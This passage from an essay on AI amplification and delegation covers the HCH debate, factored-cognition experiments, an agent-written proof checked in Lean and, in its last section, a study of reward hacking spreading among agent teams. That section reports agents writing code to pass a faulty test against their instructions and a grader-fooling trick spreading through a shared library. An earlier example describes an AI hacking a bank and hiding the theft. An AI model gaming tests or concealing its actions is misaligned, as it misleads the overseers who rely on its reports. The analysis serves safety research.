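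They also discuss AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which improved by searching ahead from a position, training a network to predict the result of the search, and searching again with the better network. Yudkowsky notes that the rules of Go always determined which side had won. A system without an outside standard can only become as good as the opinion it settles on. Christiano grants that his method works no better than letting the person think for as long as she likes, but he expects people to converge on good enough answers, even if each has only a short time. This is the old competence claim about human reflection, and the experiments on philosophers give it little support for moral questions.

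### Knowledge that does not come in pieces

Some thinking may be impossible to divide. The essay *Intuition* quotes a version of this objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, about the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. When people asked Ramanujan how he had solved a hard problem immediately, he said he had asked himself what the answer should be, realized it was a continued fraction, and then asked which one. In a tree of copies of an ordinary mathematician, one copy could ask another the same two questions, but the other would not know the answers.

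The essay argues that Ramanujan used the same kind of thought as everyone else. Everybody relies on mental steps they can't inspect, such as judging where a ball will land or knowing that 8 × 5 is 40. The essay calls these steps "primitives" because they seem to the thinker to have no parts. Ramanujan's were just much more powerful. People usually acquire new primitives through years of practice. Someone who thought for decades could therefore develop them, but a tree of copies who each think for an hour mostly has to work with those the person started with, even if that person is an expert.

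One reply is that the tree can use an intuition without explaining it, if the intuition has a good record. Mathematicians could trust Ramanujan on a new formula because they had proved many of his earlier ones. This works for the types of claims they can check. A good record is less reassuring if the source of the intuition has aims of its own, since it might give true answers for years to be trusted on a question that nobody can check. The reply also doesn't help someone whose moral intuitions have no such record.

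Wei Dai, a longtime participant in discussions of Christiano's work, argues that division loses ordinary knowledge too. A good translator can't write down most of what she knows about a language, but she uses it when she reads a whole sentence in context. Copies of her that each receive only a word or two can't use it, so their translation is too literal. Dai thinks dividing up a request for help causes the same problem. A person relies on a lifetime's sense of other people to understand what someone wants and would object to, and she can apply it only when she sees the whole request.

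Christiano wanted to keep the pieces small because a long message leaves more room for manipulating its reader. He accepted that the copies would lose some abilities, and hoped they could make up for it by learning from books and from people outside the tree. Dai answered that this learning would raise the same dilemma. If the copies learn from other people in large pieces, they risk manipulating those people and learning the results, and if they learn in small pieces, they lose the same tacit knowledge.

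In Dai's example, someone asks an AI to make money, and it hacks into his bank because it doesn't realize that this is against his morals. Christiano calls this a failure of competence. It would be a failure of character, in his sense, if the AI hid the theft so that its user couldn't correct it. He thinks the tree can do without some understanding as long as its user stays in control. That distinction is useful for small mistakes that someone can reverse, but good intentions don't help a person who can't recognize that an important request is harmful.

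### Experiments on divided work

Around 2019, the research nonprofit Ought tried dividing work among people, under the name factored cognition. In one experiment, participants judged arguments about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument but not the review or the other steps. They caught some bad arguments but disagreed so much about individual steps that the method was fragile even for short arguments. The result was consistent with Dai's worry, though the participants were strangers rather than copies of one careful person.

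Researchers can now run trees of models. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains agents to delegate parts of a task to new instances of themselves, which can delegate further. The agents must learn when to delegate, how to word the smaller task and how to combine the results. This structure is close to that of HCHᴾ, but the agents are trained to succeed at the task rather than to resemble a person.

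*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) shows that every problem a computer can solve can be divided recursively, and that dividing it can greatly reduce how much the model must keep in its context at once. This doesn't settle the dispute. Any computation consists of tiny steps that clerks could in principle carry out, but Yudkowsky's point was that the clerks might not understand what they were computing, and the theorem is consistent with that. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the right division.

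Better evidence on difficult problems comes from mathematics. In early December 2026, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano posted two papers, 261 pages in all, on a conjecture that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984. Whole numbers can be split into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems, and a structure called the class group measures how badly. One of the conjecture's predictions concerns the elements of the class group that give the identity when five copies are combined. It says that the average number of these elements, taken over the number systems called imaginary quadratic fields, is exactly 2. Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that a team of AI agents called Cogentic generated the proof.

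Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for the number three in 1971, but for five, nobody had even shown that the average was finite. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* that the agents ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, and that Cogentic wrote the main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and they passed.

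This is strong evidence that a team of agents can solve a problem that defeated experts for decades, and it weakens the Ramanujan objection as a prediction about what such teams can achieve. It doesn't show that the crucial insight came in pieces, because a single agent might have had it in one stretch of reasoning, and Pagano was there to help. The agents in these systems also don't have to be interchangeable copies. 雷峰网's *Google 又把 Agent 玩出新高度* describes a Google system in which one agent splits up the task, another looks for errors and a third tries to build counterexamples. Giving agents different jobs may prevent some of the mistakes that identical voters would share.

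Lean also provides the outside standard that Yudkowsky found in Go. Nobody has to understand the whole proof to trust it, since a person can read the short statement of the theorem and a computer can check the proof. Dividing the work into tiny steps that no one understands is safe here because the product is only a proof. The same agents might write a program that works but also sends out cellphone signals, so their success with proofs tells us very little about their character. There is also no equivalent of Lean for checking an answer to the electrician's question about whether a tax is fair.

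### When one copy cheats

An automatic check helps only if it is sound. tbreak reports that in a swarm of mathematics agents, a trick for fooling the grader spread through a shared library even though about a quarter of the agents objected.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this kind of spread, with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which was faulty and failed every correct program. The agent's instructions were to avoid tailoring its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

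Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the record labeled as accepted, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

Vaid traced the initial cheating to one sentence in the team members' instructions, not to their being in a team. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team members given this sentence cheated. So did 30 of 68 agents who read it while working alone. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated.

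Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So the effect is common but not universal. Vaid also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did.

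Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats, nearly all labeled as rejected, 59 still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because the accepted label works as permission and because the code shows how to pass a test that honest work always fails. The second cause would explain why even rejected cheats spread.

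The timing of honest teammates' warnings mattered. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, and 82 percent cheated if the record had already accepted the cheat. In a team with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

Cheating also spread where nothing was labeled as accepted. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

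The habit of cheating carried over more often when the agent could remember the first conversation. Some agents solved a second problem, which had an empty record, in the same conversation as the first. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70 percent cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

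These results count against the form of the character claim that a developer would most like to use, because she can't conclude from one copy's honesty when tested alone that a thousand copies working together will be honest. Yudkowsky described a different failure, in which every part behaves well but the whole does not. Here, each cheating agent broke a rule in its own instructions, so an inspector could have caught it by looking at that agent's work. The thought experiment stipulates that its honest person stays honest, but real people break rules more readily after seeing others do so, and a faithful imitation of an ordinary programmer might cheat too.

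Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with an impossible test, so the experiments don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary work. They do suggest that isolating the copies would make a tree safer. In HCH, copies working on neighboring questions never see one another's work, and each starts fresh, which should remove most of the routes by which cheating spread in Vaid's teams. A copy could still pass a dishonest answer up to the copy that asked for it. Isolation also has the drawback Dai described: a copy that sees only a small piece of the problem is harder to corrupt but less likely to understand what the person at the top wanted.
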